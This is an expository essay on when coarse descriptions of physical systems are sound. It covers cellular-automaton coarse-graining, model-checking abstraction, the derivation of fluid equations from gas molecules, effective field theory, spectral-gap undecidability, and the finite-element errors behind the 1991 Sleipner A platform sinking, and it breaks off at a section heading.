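# Soundness of Abstraction in Formal Reasoning about Physical Systems at Several Scales

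## What it means for a coarse description to be sound

Engineers and scientists almost never reason about a physical system in full detail. A civil engineer treats concrete as a uniform material, and a chip designer treats a range of voltages as a single 0 or 1. Such a description is an abstraction, which keeps some features of the system and omits the rest. Formal reasoning depends entirely on abstraction, because it means proving theorems about a mathematical description of the system. An abstraction is sound if those theorems remain true when the omitted detail is restored.

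Physicists faced the problem of whether a coarse description is sound when they derived the laws of bulk matter from the motion of particles, and computer scientists faced it when they tried to check programs with too many states to examine one by one. The two fields use different names for largely the same mathematics.

### Levels, maps and the commuting condition

When one description of a system omits detail that another keeps, the first is called the coarse level and the second the fine level. The terms are relative, so a chip designer's 0s and 1s are coarse compared with the voltages but fine compared with the program that runs on the chip.

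An abstraction map is a function that sends each fine state to the coarse state that describes it. It is many-to-one, since otherwise no detail would be lost. For example, let the fine state be the full date, and let the map send each date to its day of the week. If today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday, whatever the date. Now let the map send each date to its month instead. 1 June and 30 June have the same coarse state, but a day later one date is still in June and the other is in July, so the current month alone does not determine the next day's month.

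The weekday map satisfies the commuting condition, and the month map violates it. The condition is that running the fine system and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting first and then running the coarse system. Write f for the fine dynamics over one coarse time step, g for the coarse dynamics and P for the abstraction map. Then, for every fine state x,

P(f(x)) = g(P(x)).

A coarse rule g with this property exists exactly when fine states that share a coarse description still share one after a step, that is, when P(x) = P(y) implies P(f(x)) = P(f(y)). Otherwise g would have to give two different outputs for the same input. This condition involves only the fine system and the map, so it can be tested before anyone knows what the coarse rule might be. Exact agreement over one step also extends to every later step, because the same argument applies to each new state. This agreement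 concerns a system left to run by itself; agreement under interventions, where someone sets a variable from outside, is a further requirement.

An abstraction, or a program that checks properties, is sound if every property it establishes also holds at the finer level it is meant to cover. A method is complete if it can establish every true property of the kind it handles. A method can easily be one without the other. A checker that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete, but both are useless. People who verify safety-critical systems usually insist on soundness and give up some completeness, because a false assurance may do far more harm than the time wasted on a false alarm.

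### Rule 128, worked in full

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each with one of a few colours, which all update at once by the same local rule. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced them in the 1940s, and physicists have since used them as simplified models of matter. In the simplest family, the cells lie in a row, there are two colours, and a cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns one of two colours to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such "elementary" rules, which Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

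In rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier, so every black region shrinks by one cell at each end per step. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) uses this rule to illustrate its method, which groups the cells in pairs and treats two fine steps as one coarse step.

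We write 1 for black and 0 for white. The state of a pair cd after two steps depends on six cells, its own two and those of the neighbouring pairs ab and ef. After two steps, c is black only if a, b, c, d and e were all black, because each step brings in one more neighbour on each side. Likewise, d is black only if b, c, d, e and f were all black.

Suppose the cells obey rule 128, and an abstraction map sends each pair of cells to black if both are black and to white otherwise. For any three adjacent pairs, the middle pair is black two steps later exactly when all six cells were black, meaning that all three pairs were black. The pairs therefore also obey rule 128, and the commuting condition holds. Someone interested only in fully black pairs can run the coarse version with half the cells and half the steps.

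The last two rows of this table show that the opposite map, in which a pair is black if either cell is black, fails. It discards the same amount of detail as the first map, since each merges three of the four possible pairs into one colour.

| Six cells at the start | Middle pair two steps later | Seen through the "both" map | Seen through the "either" map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 11 11 | 11 | black, black, black → black | black, black, black → black |
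| 01 11 11 | 01 | white, black, black → white | black, black, black → black |
| 10 11 11 | 00 | white, black, black → white | black, black, black → white |

The "either" map turns both 01 11 11 and 10 11 11 into three black pairs, but one of these starts leads to a black pair and the other to a white one. No coarse rule can reproduce both results, because it would have to give two different outcomes for the same three black pairs. Soundness therefore depends on the dynamics as well as the map.

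Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers only facts that the coarse variables can express. For example, if rule 128 starts from the row 01 11 11 10, the "both" map gives white, black, black, white, and the coarse rule correctly predicts four white pairs at the next coarse step. The actual cells are then 00 01 10 00, with two adjacent black cells split between the middle pairs. It is therefore true that no pair is black but false that no cell is black, and the coarse model cannot express the second claim. It also does not describe the odd-numbered fine steps, which fall between coarse steps.

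### How common are exact coarse descriptions?

Israeli and Goldenfeld wanted to test a pessimistic argument of Wolfram's. Learning the state of some systems after a million steps seems to require running all million steps or doing equivalent work. Wolfram suggested that such systems are common in nature and explain why physicists find complex systems so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld objected that the argument assumes someone wants every detail, when a coarse answer is usually enough and the coarse dynamics might be simple.

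They tried to find a coarse version of each of the 256 elementary rules. For blocks of N cells, they computed how every triple of neighbouring blocks determines the middle block after N steps. They then looked for a map from blocks to coarse colours that satisfied a commuting condition: whenever two triples have the same coarse colours, their resulting middle blocks must also share a colour. The condition had to hold without exception. They excluded maps that send every block to one colour, because these always satisfy it. One search tried every way of assigning two colours to the blocks. There are 14 such maps for blocks of two cells and 65,534 for blocks of four, but over four billion for blocks of five, so this search stopped at four. A second search started by merging two block states into one colour, then made any further mergers the condition required, until either the condition held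 or all the states had the same colour. The coarse automata it found often had many more than two colours.

Together the searches found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rules whose patterns look random. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror-image and colour-swapped forms. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether there was some deeper obstacle, but suspected a shortage of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, made the search much faster by assigning colours to blocks one at a time and backtracking as soon as an assignment broke the condition. They covered all block sizes up to seven on a laptop, whereas a brute-force search would have had to check about 3.4 × 10³⁸ maps at size seven alone. They found 56 coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another that had not turned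 up at smaller sizes, all with blocks of five or six. The same 16 rules still had none, and they left open whether larger blocks would help.

More strikingly, even a rule that can carry out any computation can have a perfectly predictable coarse version. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, given the right starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that rule 110 never generates the block 01010, which can occur only in the starting row. The coarse version divides the row into blocks of five cells and labels 01010 black and every other block white. After one coarse step every block is white, and it stays white. The commuting condition holds exactly, but the coarse version carries almost no information, as Israeli and Goldenfeld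 conceded.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's better example is a 14-colour automaton, designed by Albert and Culik, that can emulate every other cellular automaton. The design leaves some entries in the rule table blank. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in so that a cell keeps its present colour, and then found a four-colour coarse version, built on pairs of cells, in which nothing ever changes. It tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the fine pattern and drops the complicated activity around them. This is a real prediction about a system that is unpredictable in general, but only about the parts that do not change.

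A coarse description can discard two kinds of detail. The fine dynamics would have erased some differences anyway, so that two merged blocks lead to identical fine states. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such detail irrelevant. Other differences persist and spread, but the coarse description hides them. This happens in rule 146. Its pattern looks random, yet if its cells are grouped in threes and a triple counts as black only when all three cells are black, the triples follow rule 128 exactly. Changing one small segment of the starting row can alter the fine pattern without limit in space and time while the coarse pattern stays the same. An exact coarse description therefore implies that the omitted detail never affects the coarse variables, but not that the detail is harmless.

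In an artificial case from the 2004 report, every cell has both a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. Ignoring the letters gives a coarse description that is exact and easy to predict, but useless if the hazard depends on the letters.

The figure of 240 out of 256 is somewhat encouraging. For randomly chosen four-colour automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a two-colour coarse version about once in 16 million attempts, compared with roughly one in three elementary rules when they grouped the cells in pairs. They attribute the difference to regularities in the table for a large block, which is enormous but generated entirely by a tiny rule. These regularities make a workable map more likely. Their numerical experiments suggest that nearly every cellular automaton has some coarse version at a large enough scale, though they did not prove this. However,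 a coarse version may be uninformative. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, observe that degenerate maps, such as collapsing all states into one, satisfy consistency conditions of this kind. The condition protects against false predictions, but the user still has to judge whether the surviving variables include the ones that matter.

### When exact agreement is too much to ask

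Few physical systems have a coarse description that is both exact and useful. Three weaker requirements are common, and they justify different conclusions.

One way to make a coarse description sound is to use an over-approximation, which permits every behaviour the fine system has and possibly more. The failed "either" map for rule 128 becomes usable if three black pairs in a row can lead to black or white, and every other combination leads to white. The coarse model no longer predicts a unique future, but we can still use it to prove, correctly, that a white pair of cells stays white for ever. When the coarse description is a specification written beforehand, engineers call the fine system a refinement of it.

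Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), give a standard illustration from model checking, the automatic search of a system's states for violations of a property. A traffic light runs from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the coarse model must allow a step from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The model can then stay in "go" for ever. A checker testing whether the light always returns to red will therefore report an endless run of "red, go, go, go", which no actual light would produce. Clarke and colleagues call such a report spurious. The method is sound, but on this abstraction it is incomplete, because it cannot prove this true property. Their remedy is to split the coarse state that caused the spurious report and try again. They proved that repeating this always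 reaches a correct verdict for properties whose violations take the form of a path or a cycle.

Only certain properties pass from an over-approximation to the fine system. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) identified a large class of them, those stating that something holds along all possible runs. If every run of the coarse model avoids a collision, so does every run of the fine system, because the coarse model allows all of the fine system's runs. Claims that some run exists do not carry over. For example, the merged traffic light has a run that stays at go for ever, which the real light lacks. If the merging respects every operation of the program, the abstraction is exact, and properties of both kinds hold in the coarse model exactly when they hold in the fine system. The paper's abstraction map corresponds to one half of a Galois connection, the pair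 of maps between levels that underlies much program analysis.

The same one-way reasoning works for systems with randomness. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a simulation relation between an abstract model and a concrete system. When this relation holds, the probability of success computed on the model is a lower bound on the concrete system's probability of success under the matching controller.

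Another relaxation keeps a single predicted future but allows a bounded error. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) argued that exact relations are too restrictive and fragile for systems that interact with the physical world, and developed approximate versions in which the observations of two systems may differ by a limited distance. If a coarse model follows the water level in a tank to within 2 centimetres at all times, and the modelled level never exceeds 95 centimetres, then the level in the finer model never exceeds 97. A proof that the coarse model stays below a limit therefore carries over to the finer model if it leaves a margin at least as large as the error.

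The words "at all times" matter in that example because a small error over one step can grow over many. Liu and Zhang define the one-step error of a coarse description as the largest distance between P(f(x)) and g(P(x)) over a chosen class of fine states x. If this error is at most ε, and one coarse step multiplies the distance between two coarse states by at most L, then the total error after n steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), as long as the fine system stays within the chosen class. With ε = 0.001 and L = ½, the total never reaches 0.002. With L = 2, the bound passes 1 by the tenth step. A one-step test on a system that amplifies small differences therefore supports only short predictions.

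The last relaxation is to require agreement only in typical cases. For the "either" map on rule 128, a crude coarse law is that every pair is white after one coarse step. This holds for 61 of the 64 ways to colour six cells. On a ring of 1,000 pairs coloured by coin flips, the chance that even one pair is still black after five coarse steps is below one in a thousand. But a ring that starts entirely black stays black for ever, so an opponent who chooses the starting row can make the law fail. A guarantee for typical states therefore depends on an assumption about where the states come from, which needs its own defence.

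### Three questions

Whether a theorem about a coarse description holds for the physical system turns on three questions:

1. Do the coarse dynamics agree with the fine dynamics, exactly or in one of the weaker senses?
2. Is the property proved of a kind that carries down to the fine level?
3. Does the finest formal model match the physical system?

Proof can settle the question about dynamics, as it did for the two maps on rule 128, and the question about properties, as it did for the traffic light, but not the question about the physical system. Suppose a technician builds a ring of lamps to follow rule 128. No theorem about the rule excludes a loose wire. She could add the wiring to the model and prove more, but then the model of the wiring would have to match the actual wires. Every chain of proofs therefore depends on an unproved claim, called the bottom-level assumption, that its finest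 model describes the physical system.

Computer scientists sometimes call their finest model "concrete", which can be mistaken for "physical". Horsman (2015), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, stresses that the concrete level in program analysis is still a mathematical object, so the map from it to the abstract level relates one mathematical object to another. A map from a physical switch to the bit 0 or 1 starts from a physical object, and Horsman argues that such a map is not a mathematical relation.

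In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) compare two routes through a diagram. One is to let the physical system run and then represent its final state, and the other is to represent its initial state and then calculate. If the results differ by no more than a set error, the diagram commutes to within that error. Scientists find out which diagrams do so by experiment, and they can only test enough starting states to gain confidence. A scientist who finds a mismatch corrects the model, whereas an engineer building a computer corrects the device.

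## Gas molecules and the equations of fluid flow

Aircraft designers and weather forecasters treat air as a continuous substance with a density, velocity and temperature at every point. They calculate its motion with the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid, or with the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. But air consists of separate molecules, about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ in a cubic centimetre, and Newton's laws govern their motion too, to a good approximation, so it should be possible to prove that the fluid description follows from the molecular one.

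David Hilbert called for such a proof in 1900, as part of the sixth of his 23 problems for mathematicians. *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, a 2013 review, says he seems to have expected the proof to go through Ludwig Boltzmann's intermediate, statistical description. The review judged the step from mechanics to that description still far from rigorous. Mathematicians have since proved every step for one idealised gas.

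### From collisions to the Boltzmann equation

The idealised gas consists of N identical hard spheres of diameter ε, which move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. Their positions and velocities, 6N numbers in three dimensions, determine the future of the gas, except for rare starting states such as those that lead to three spheres colliding at once.

In 1872 Boltzmann replaced all these numbers with one function, f(t, x, v), the density at time t of particles with position x and velocity v. To obtain f from the fine state, one counts the particles in each small range of positions and velocities and forgets which particle is which. His equation has the form

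∂f/∂t + v·∇f = gain − loss.

The left side describes particles coasting in straight lines. The loss term counts collisions that change a particle's velocity from v to something else, and the gain term counts collisions that leave a particle with velocity v.

The collision terms cause the difficulty, because they depend on how often two particles with given velocities are about to touch, and f describes only single particles. The exact equation for single particles therefore contains the distribution of pairs, the equation for pairs contains the distribution of triples, and so on up to all N. Boltzmann avoided this chain of equations by assuming that two particles about to collide are statistically independent, which discards the correlations between them. The density of such pairs is then f(v) times f(w), where w is the second particle's velocity, and the equation for f contains no other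 distribution.

Independence cannot hold exactly, because every collision leaves two particles with correlated velocities. But this correlation affects later collisions only if the two particles meet again, directly or through a chain of other particles. Such recollisions are rare in a dilute gas because the spheres are tiny compared with the distances between them.

### From the Boltzmann equation to fluid flow

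Collisions between hard spheres conserve the number of particles, their total momentum and their total energy. The collision term in Boltzmann's equation therefore vanishes when we multiply the equation by 1, v or |v|²/2 and integrate over all velocities. This gives conservation laws at each point for mass, momentum and energy, respectively.

These laws still contain too many unknowns, since the flow of momentum and energy depends on the full spread of velocities. Frequent collisions push the velocities near each point towards a bell-shaped curve, the Maxwell distribution. The local density, mean velocity and temperature completely determine this distribution, and substituting it into the conservation laws gives the Euler equations. Small departures from the Maxwell distribution produce viscosity and heat conduction. The second step therefore averages out the detailed shape of the velocity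 distribution and keeps five numbers at each point: the density, the temperature and the three components of mean velocity.

### What Deng, Hani and Ma proved

In 1975, Oscar Lanford rigorously derived Boltzmann's equation from the motion of hard spheres, but only for a fraction of the mean free time, the average time between a particle's collisions (about 0.15 nanoseconds in ordinary air). Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* that the proof writes f as a sum over possible collision histories, which converges only for short times. Over longer times, collisions probably link so many particles that a large share of the gas belongs to a single connected history.

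Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this restriction in 2024 by dividing time into short layers. At each layer they split off the part of the distribution in which the particles are independent, which Boltzmann's equation describes, and traced the earlier history of only the correlated remainder. Correlations are associated with loops in the collision history, and a loop usually requires a particle to hit a small target, which contributes a small factor, some power of ε. To show that these factors outweigh the enormous number of possible histories, they used an algorithm that breaks each history into pieces of one or two collisions and tracks the constraints on each piece.

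Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert’s Sixth Problem*, then continued to the fluid equations. Their spheres move in a two- or three-dimensional periodic box, where a particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side, so there are no walls. The starting positions and velocities are random and nearly independent. Two limits follow, in a fixed order:

1. The number of spheres goes to infinity and their diameter to zero, while Nε² stays fixed (in three dimensions). This keeps the mean free path, the average distance between a particle's collisions, roughly constant, and gives the Boltzmann equation.
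2. The collision rate goes to infinity. This gives the compressible Euler equations or, for slow flows close to equilibrium, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations with heat transport.

The result holds for as long as the limiting equations have a smooth solution, however many collisions occur in that time. It settles the question of dynamics for this gas, but in one of the weaker senses, because the two levels agree only in the limit and for typical starting states.

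Gao (2025), in *Comment on “Hilbert’s Sixth Problem”*, accepted the mathematics but objected to the physics. The total volume of the spheres is proportional to Nε³, which is ε times a fixed number, so the share of the box they fill goes to zero as ε does. The theorem therefore concerns dilute gases and not liquids. This objection is correct, but it matters less for ordinary air, where molecules fill less than a thousandth of the volume, than for water, where they practically touch. Bodineau and colleagues also regard the direct route from particles to dense fluids as far from understood, and report that mathematicians have completed it only for models with added randomness. They add that the proof does not cover long-range forces like those between real molecules, and that shock waves violate its smoothness assumptions. *On particles and waves* (2026), an appraisal of Deng's work, likewise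 credits the three with carrying out Hilbert's limiting processes for a rarefied hard-sphere gas.

Nitrogen and oxygen molecules are not hard spheres either. Applying the conclusion to air requires the bottom-level assumption that they behave enough like hard spheres. The evidence for this assumption comes from measurements on real gases.

### Typical and exceptional microstates

Deng, Hani and Ma proved convergence in probability. If the starting state is random, the probability that the gas differs from the prediction by more than any fixed amount goes to zero in the limit. In this sense the theorem holds for almost all initial microstates, but Josef Loschmidt's 1876 objection to Boltzmann shows that there are exceptions.

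Suppose that 100 molecules start in the left half of a box and spread out until they fill it evenly, and that all their velocities are then reversed at once. Newton's laws also hold with time reversed, so the molecules retrace their paths and gather in the left half again. Boltzmann's equation predicts that they stay spread out, because it implies that the entropy of an isolated gas never decreases. The reversal hardly changes f, since about as many molecules were moving left as right. The microstates before and after the reversal therefore have nearly the same coarse description but different futures, so the commuting condition fails.

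Such states are extremely rare. Newtonian motion preserves volume in the space of microstates, so the states whose molecules will all be in the left half after a given time occupy the same volume as the states whose molecules are all there now. For 100 molecules, this volume is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the total, or about 10⁻³⁰.

Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2016), in *One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit*, examined where the exceptional states enter Lanford's proof. Boltzmann assumed that particles about to collide have independent velocities. Particles that have just collided have related velocities, but they are normally moving apart, so the assumption still holds. After a reversal, the same particles are moving towards each other, and it fails. Lanford's argument neglects sets of problematic configurations because their probability vanishes in the limit. Those sets are not symmetric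 under time reversal, which is how reversible laws can lead to an irreversible equation. Bodineau and colleagues also constructed starting distributions that depart from Lanford's assumptions only inside such tiny sets, and showed that his conclusion then fails.

Someone who can choose the starting state can choose a rare exception, such as the all-black ring under rule 128. Nobody can do this in a gas. A small error in a molecule's position in air grows more than a hundredfold with each collision, and so by a factor of over 10²⁰ after ten. A slightly inaccurate reversal of the molecules' motion therefore soon stops retracing the past.

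Other systems are easier to reverse. In 1950 Erwin Hahn worked with atomic nuclei whose combined magnetic signal had faded because they had fallen out of step. He applied radio pulses to them, and the signal came back. Before the last pulse, a measurement of the total magnetisation could not have distinguished this sample from a truly disordered one. Anyone who relies on a guarantee for typical states therefore has to argue either that the states arise as if at random, or that the process that produces them cannot produce the exceptional ones.

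The fluid equations themselves can also break down under a specially selected force. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that a smooth force can make a Navier–Stokes flow develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs such a flow for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts from rest and its energy stays finite throughout. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, the flow is a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up, and the enormous terms in the equations must cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth. A second AI model checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

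Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, extended the construction to produce a singular flow near every smooth flow, with the same initial velocity. Being near every smooth flow does not make singular flows likely. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every real number, yet a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction. The forces that produce these singular flows are a problem for the equations mainly because someone can design them.

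According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the solution has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules. As a real vortex sped up, the assumption of constant density would fail near the speed of sound. If the vortex kept shrinking, it would also become too small for the gas to behave as a continuous fluid.

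### Where the fluid equations stop applying

In a gas, that size depends on the mean free path, which is about 68 nanometres in air at room temperature and pressure. The Knudsen number, Kn, is the mean free path divided by the size of the system. The second limit in the derivation takes Kn to zero, but in a real device Kn has a definite, nonzero value.

| Passage filled with air | Knudsen number | Suitable description |
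|---|---|---|
| Pipe 1 millimetre wide | 68 nm ÷ 1,000,000 nm = 0.000068 | Ordinary fluid equations |
| Channel 1 micrometre wide | 68 nm ÷ 1,000 nm = 0.068 | Fluid equations with slip at the walls |
| Gap of 10 nanometres | 68 nm ÷ 10 nm = 6.8 | Boltzmann equation or particle simulation |

By a common rule of thumb, the ordinary equations, which assume that the gas touching a wall is at rest, work up to a Knudsen number of about 0.001. Between about 0.001 and 0.1, the equations still describe the interior, but the calculation has to allow for gas sliding along the walls. Above 0.1, the fluid equations themselves become unreliable. For air, these thresholds correspond to passages 68 micrometres and 0.68 micrometres wide.

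In the pipe, the usual correction for slip multiplies the flow rate by 1 + 8Kn, an increase of 0.05 per cent, which makes no practical difference. Between two flat walls 1 micrometre apart, the factor is 1 + 6Kn, and the flow is about 41 per cent greater than the uncorrected equations predict. A valid proof about those equations could therefore give a flow rate that is much too low.

In the 10-nanometre gap, a molecule typically crosses from wall to wall several times before it meets another molecule, so collisions cannot maintain the Maxwell distribution. A cube of that width contains only about 25 molecules on average, and the number fluctuates randomly by around 20 per cent. Boltzmann's equation still predicts averages, because its derivation requires a dilute gas but not frequent collisions. Hard disk read heads have flown at about this height above the spinning platter, and hard disk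 designers use corrections calculated from Boltzmann's equation.

### When a ratio of scales bounds the error

When the Knudsen number (Kn) is small, the corrections to the fluid equations come in increasing powers of Kn. A large separation of scales therefore makes the coarse description plausible and also gives an estimate of its error. Particle physicists use the same idea in effective field theory, a method for calculating what happens at low energies without knowing what happens at high ones.

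Let E be the energy of an experiment and M the mass of the lightest particle that the theory leaves out, expressed as an energy. Physicists list the interactions that the known symmetries allow among the remaining particles, and sort them by powers of E/M. They measure the strengths of the first few interactions and drop the rest.

In 1975, Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone gave this practice a firm basis with their decoupling theorem, which concerns quantum field theories with both light and heavy particles. At energies E far below the heavy particles' mass M, the heavy particles change the constants of the light theory, such as its masses and charges, which experimenters have to measure anyway. Every other effect of the heavy particles shrinks as a power of E/M, typically the square. Physicists can therefore estimate how much the omitted detail matters without knowing exactly what that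 detail is.

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, for example, decays through the W boson. The muon has a mass of 0.106 GeV and the W boson a mass of 80.4 GeV. Enrico Fermi's theory of such decays, from the 1930s, has no W boson and treats the particles as interacting at a single point. The square of the mass ratio, 0.106/80.4, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and leaving out the W boson changes the calculated decay rate by roughly one part in a million.

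The theorem holds order by order in a series of approximations, and only if the light theory is consistent without the heavy particles. It can also fail if a particle is heavy because it interacts strongly with the light ones. The top quark gets its mass from its interaction with the Higgs field, and some of its effects on lighter particles grow with that mass. Physicists used these effects to estimate the top quark's mass before they discovered it in 1995.

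Even a tiny error can matter when the claim is that something never happens. In a theory of electromagnetism alone, muons are stable. Adding the weak force barely changes most of the muon's measurable properties, but it makes every muon decay, after 2.2 microseconds on average.

### No general method for every material

Physicists often move from small scales to large ones by renormalisation. Each step averages over the shortest remaining distances and adjusts the constants in the equations to compensate. The sequence of descriptions, called a renormalisation flow, often settles at a fixed point that describes how the material behaves at large scales. But for some models, no algorithm can predict the end point, even though each step is easy to calculate.

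Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, studied the spectral gap, which is the energy difference between the lowest state of a quantum material and the next one up. The gap determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures. They constructed models of particles on an infinite grid in which the interactions between neighbours encode a computer program. Whether a model has a gap depends on whether its program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program halts, so no algorithm can determine whether every model has a gap. For some models, the axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap.

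*Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) constructs a renormalisation flow for the same family of models. Each step is efficient to compute and preserves the presence or absence of a gap. The flow always approaches one of two fixed points, one with a gap and one without, but no algorithm can determine which in every case. Like rule 110, these models have simple local rules and unpredictable long-run behaviour, but here the coarse description keeps the property that can't be predicted.

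*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) shows that, for infinite one-dimensional chains, an algorithm can produce upper bounds that converge on the true gap, but no general algorithm can produce lower bounds that do so. Guaranteeing that a gap exists requires a positive lower bound. Whether a gap exists is undecidable even when the gap is known to be either zero or at least 1.

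These theorems rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible material, but they do not show that silicon, or any other particular material, is beyond calculation. Undecidability applies to an infinite family of models, and Cubitt and his colleagues designed theirs with elaborate interactions that no known material has. It also depends on infinite size, because a powerful enough computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of any finite sample. Extrapolating from small samples is still risky in the constructed models, where the gap may appear settled until the sample is large enough for the encoded program to finish.

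For chains, *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour is unstable, which suggests that it needs finer tuning than a real material would have. For an individual model, an argument specific to that model can often settle whether there is a spectral gap. In 1987, for example, Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved that a particular chain of quantum magnets has a gap.

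## The Sleipner A platform and the averaging of materials

Structural engineers model concrete as a uniform material, then divide it into a limited number of blocks so that a computer can calculate the forces in it. Both steps discard detail. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank partly because the blocks in the model were too coarse and badly shaped near the joint that failed.

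### The sinking

The base of the Sleipner A platform was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The 32 small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top. They filled with seawater once the tops of the cells were under water, so their walls had to withstand the water's pressure.

Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that a base like Sleipner A's goes about 20 metres deeper during construction than in service, so that the deck can float over it. On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors, which had built the base, was lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger when a tricell wall broke about 5 metres short of the planned depth and water poured into a shaft. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS* that the base sank about 18 minutes after the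 first bang and that all 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The total loss was about $700 million.

The base imploded on the way down, so the investigators had no wreck to examine. Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, considered 24 other possible causes before blaming the tricell walls and their joints, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Norwegian Contractors reached the same main conclusion, and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) adds that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it.

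### What a finite-element mesh can guarantee

The designers had calculated the forces with the finite element method. In this method, the engineer divides the structure into blocks, called elements, which meet at their corners. The computer finds the corner displacements at which the forces on every corner balance, using a simple formula to fill in the displacement inside each element. It then calculates the stresses from how steeply the displacement changes within each element. The stresses are usually less accurate than the displacements, because the method balances forces at the corners but only approximately between them.

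The Sleipner model had 23,000 elements. Where the wall failed, the calculated shear force, which tends to slide one part of the wall past the next, was 53 per cent of the correct value. This shortfall is the source of the widely repeated figure of 47 per cent, which also appears in an excerpt from a report by SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigators. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, gives a shortfall of about 45 per cent, and *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers 2004) gives 43. By these figures, the true force was between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated one.

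A few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the error. In NAFEMS's simplified version, the wall is 5 metres wide and water presses evenly on it. A pressure of 1 newton per square metre on a strip 1 metre high gives a total load of 5 newtons. By symmetry, each end carries half of this, so the shear force there is 2.5 newtons, however stiff the concrete is.

The shear falls steadily from this value at the ends to zero in the middle, which makes a coarse mesh risky. Suppose N equal elements span the wall and each gives one value, correct at its centre. The outermost centre is half an element from the end, so its value underestimates the shear at the end by a fraction 1/N. The error is 25 per cent with four elements, 17 per cent with six and 5 per cent with 20.

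Wackers reports that the designers reduced the elements from six to four after filling in the sharp corners of the tricells, and expected no loss of accuracy. The elements were also skewed. NAFEMS found that with similarly distorted elements, even the value at an element's centre was wrong by 48 per cent, and using it for the end of the wall gave an error of 62 per cent. According to *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), the designers extrapolated to the end of the wall along a parabola, although the true shear follows a straight line.

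Mathematicians have proved that the finite element method converges. A typical theorem states that

error ≤ C hᵖ,

where h is the size of the largest element and p depends on the type of element. C depends on the exact solution and on how distorted the elements are. If the exact solution is smooth enough and the elements keep reasonable shapes, the error goes to zero as the mesh becomes finer. But the theorem gives no figure for a particular mesh unless the engineer can put a number on C, and the exact solution is what the engineer is trying to find.

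Refining the mesh does not always reduce the error. In one of NAFEMS's tests, the error grew when the mesh went from two elements per edge to four, and began to fall only after that. At a sharp inner corner, the elastic equations make the stress infinite, so the calculated stress there never settles on a value. For Sleipner, NAFEMS found that the calculated forces approached the true ones from below, so a coarse mesh made the wall look safer than it was.

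Engineers can refine the mesh and check whether the answer changes, which is good evidence but not a proof. They can also choose a more reliable output. NAFEMS showed that adding up the forces at the corners of the elements gives the exact shear on any mesh, even when the computed stresses are badly wrong.

Wackers accepts the technical findings but disputes that the designers made an error. An outside reviewer had raised concerns about long, narrow elements, and the team checked its irregular elements and corrected some. It kept those in the tricells, whose angles were 13 and 26 degrees away from square, because a handbook for the software allowed up to 45. This is a reasonable defence of the designers' conduct, but the handbook's rule of thumb about angles did not give them a bound on the error in their results.

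### The reinforcement was a separate error

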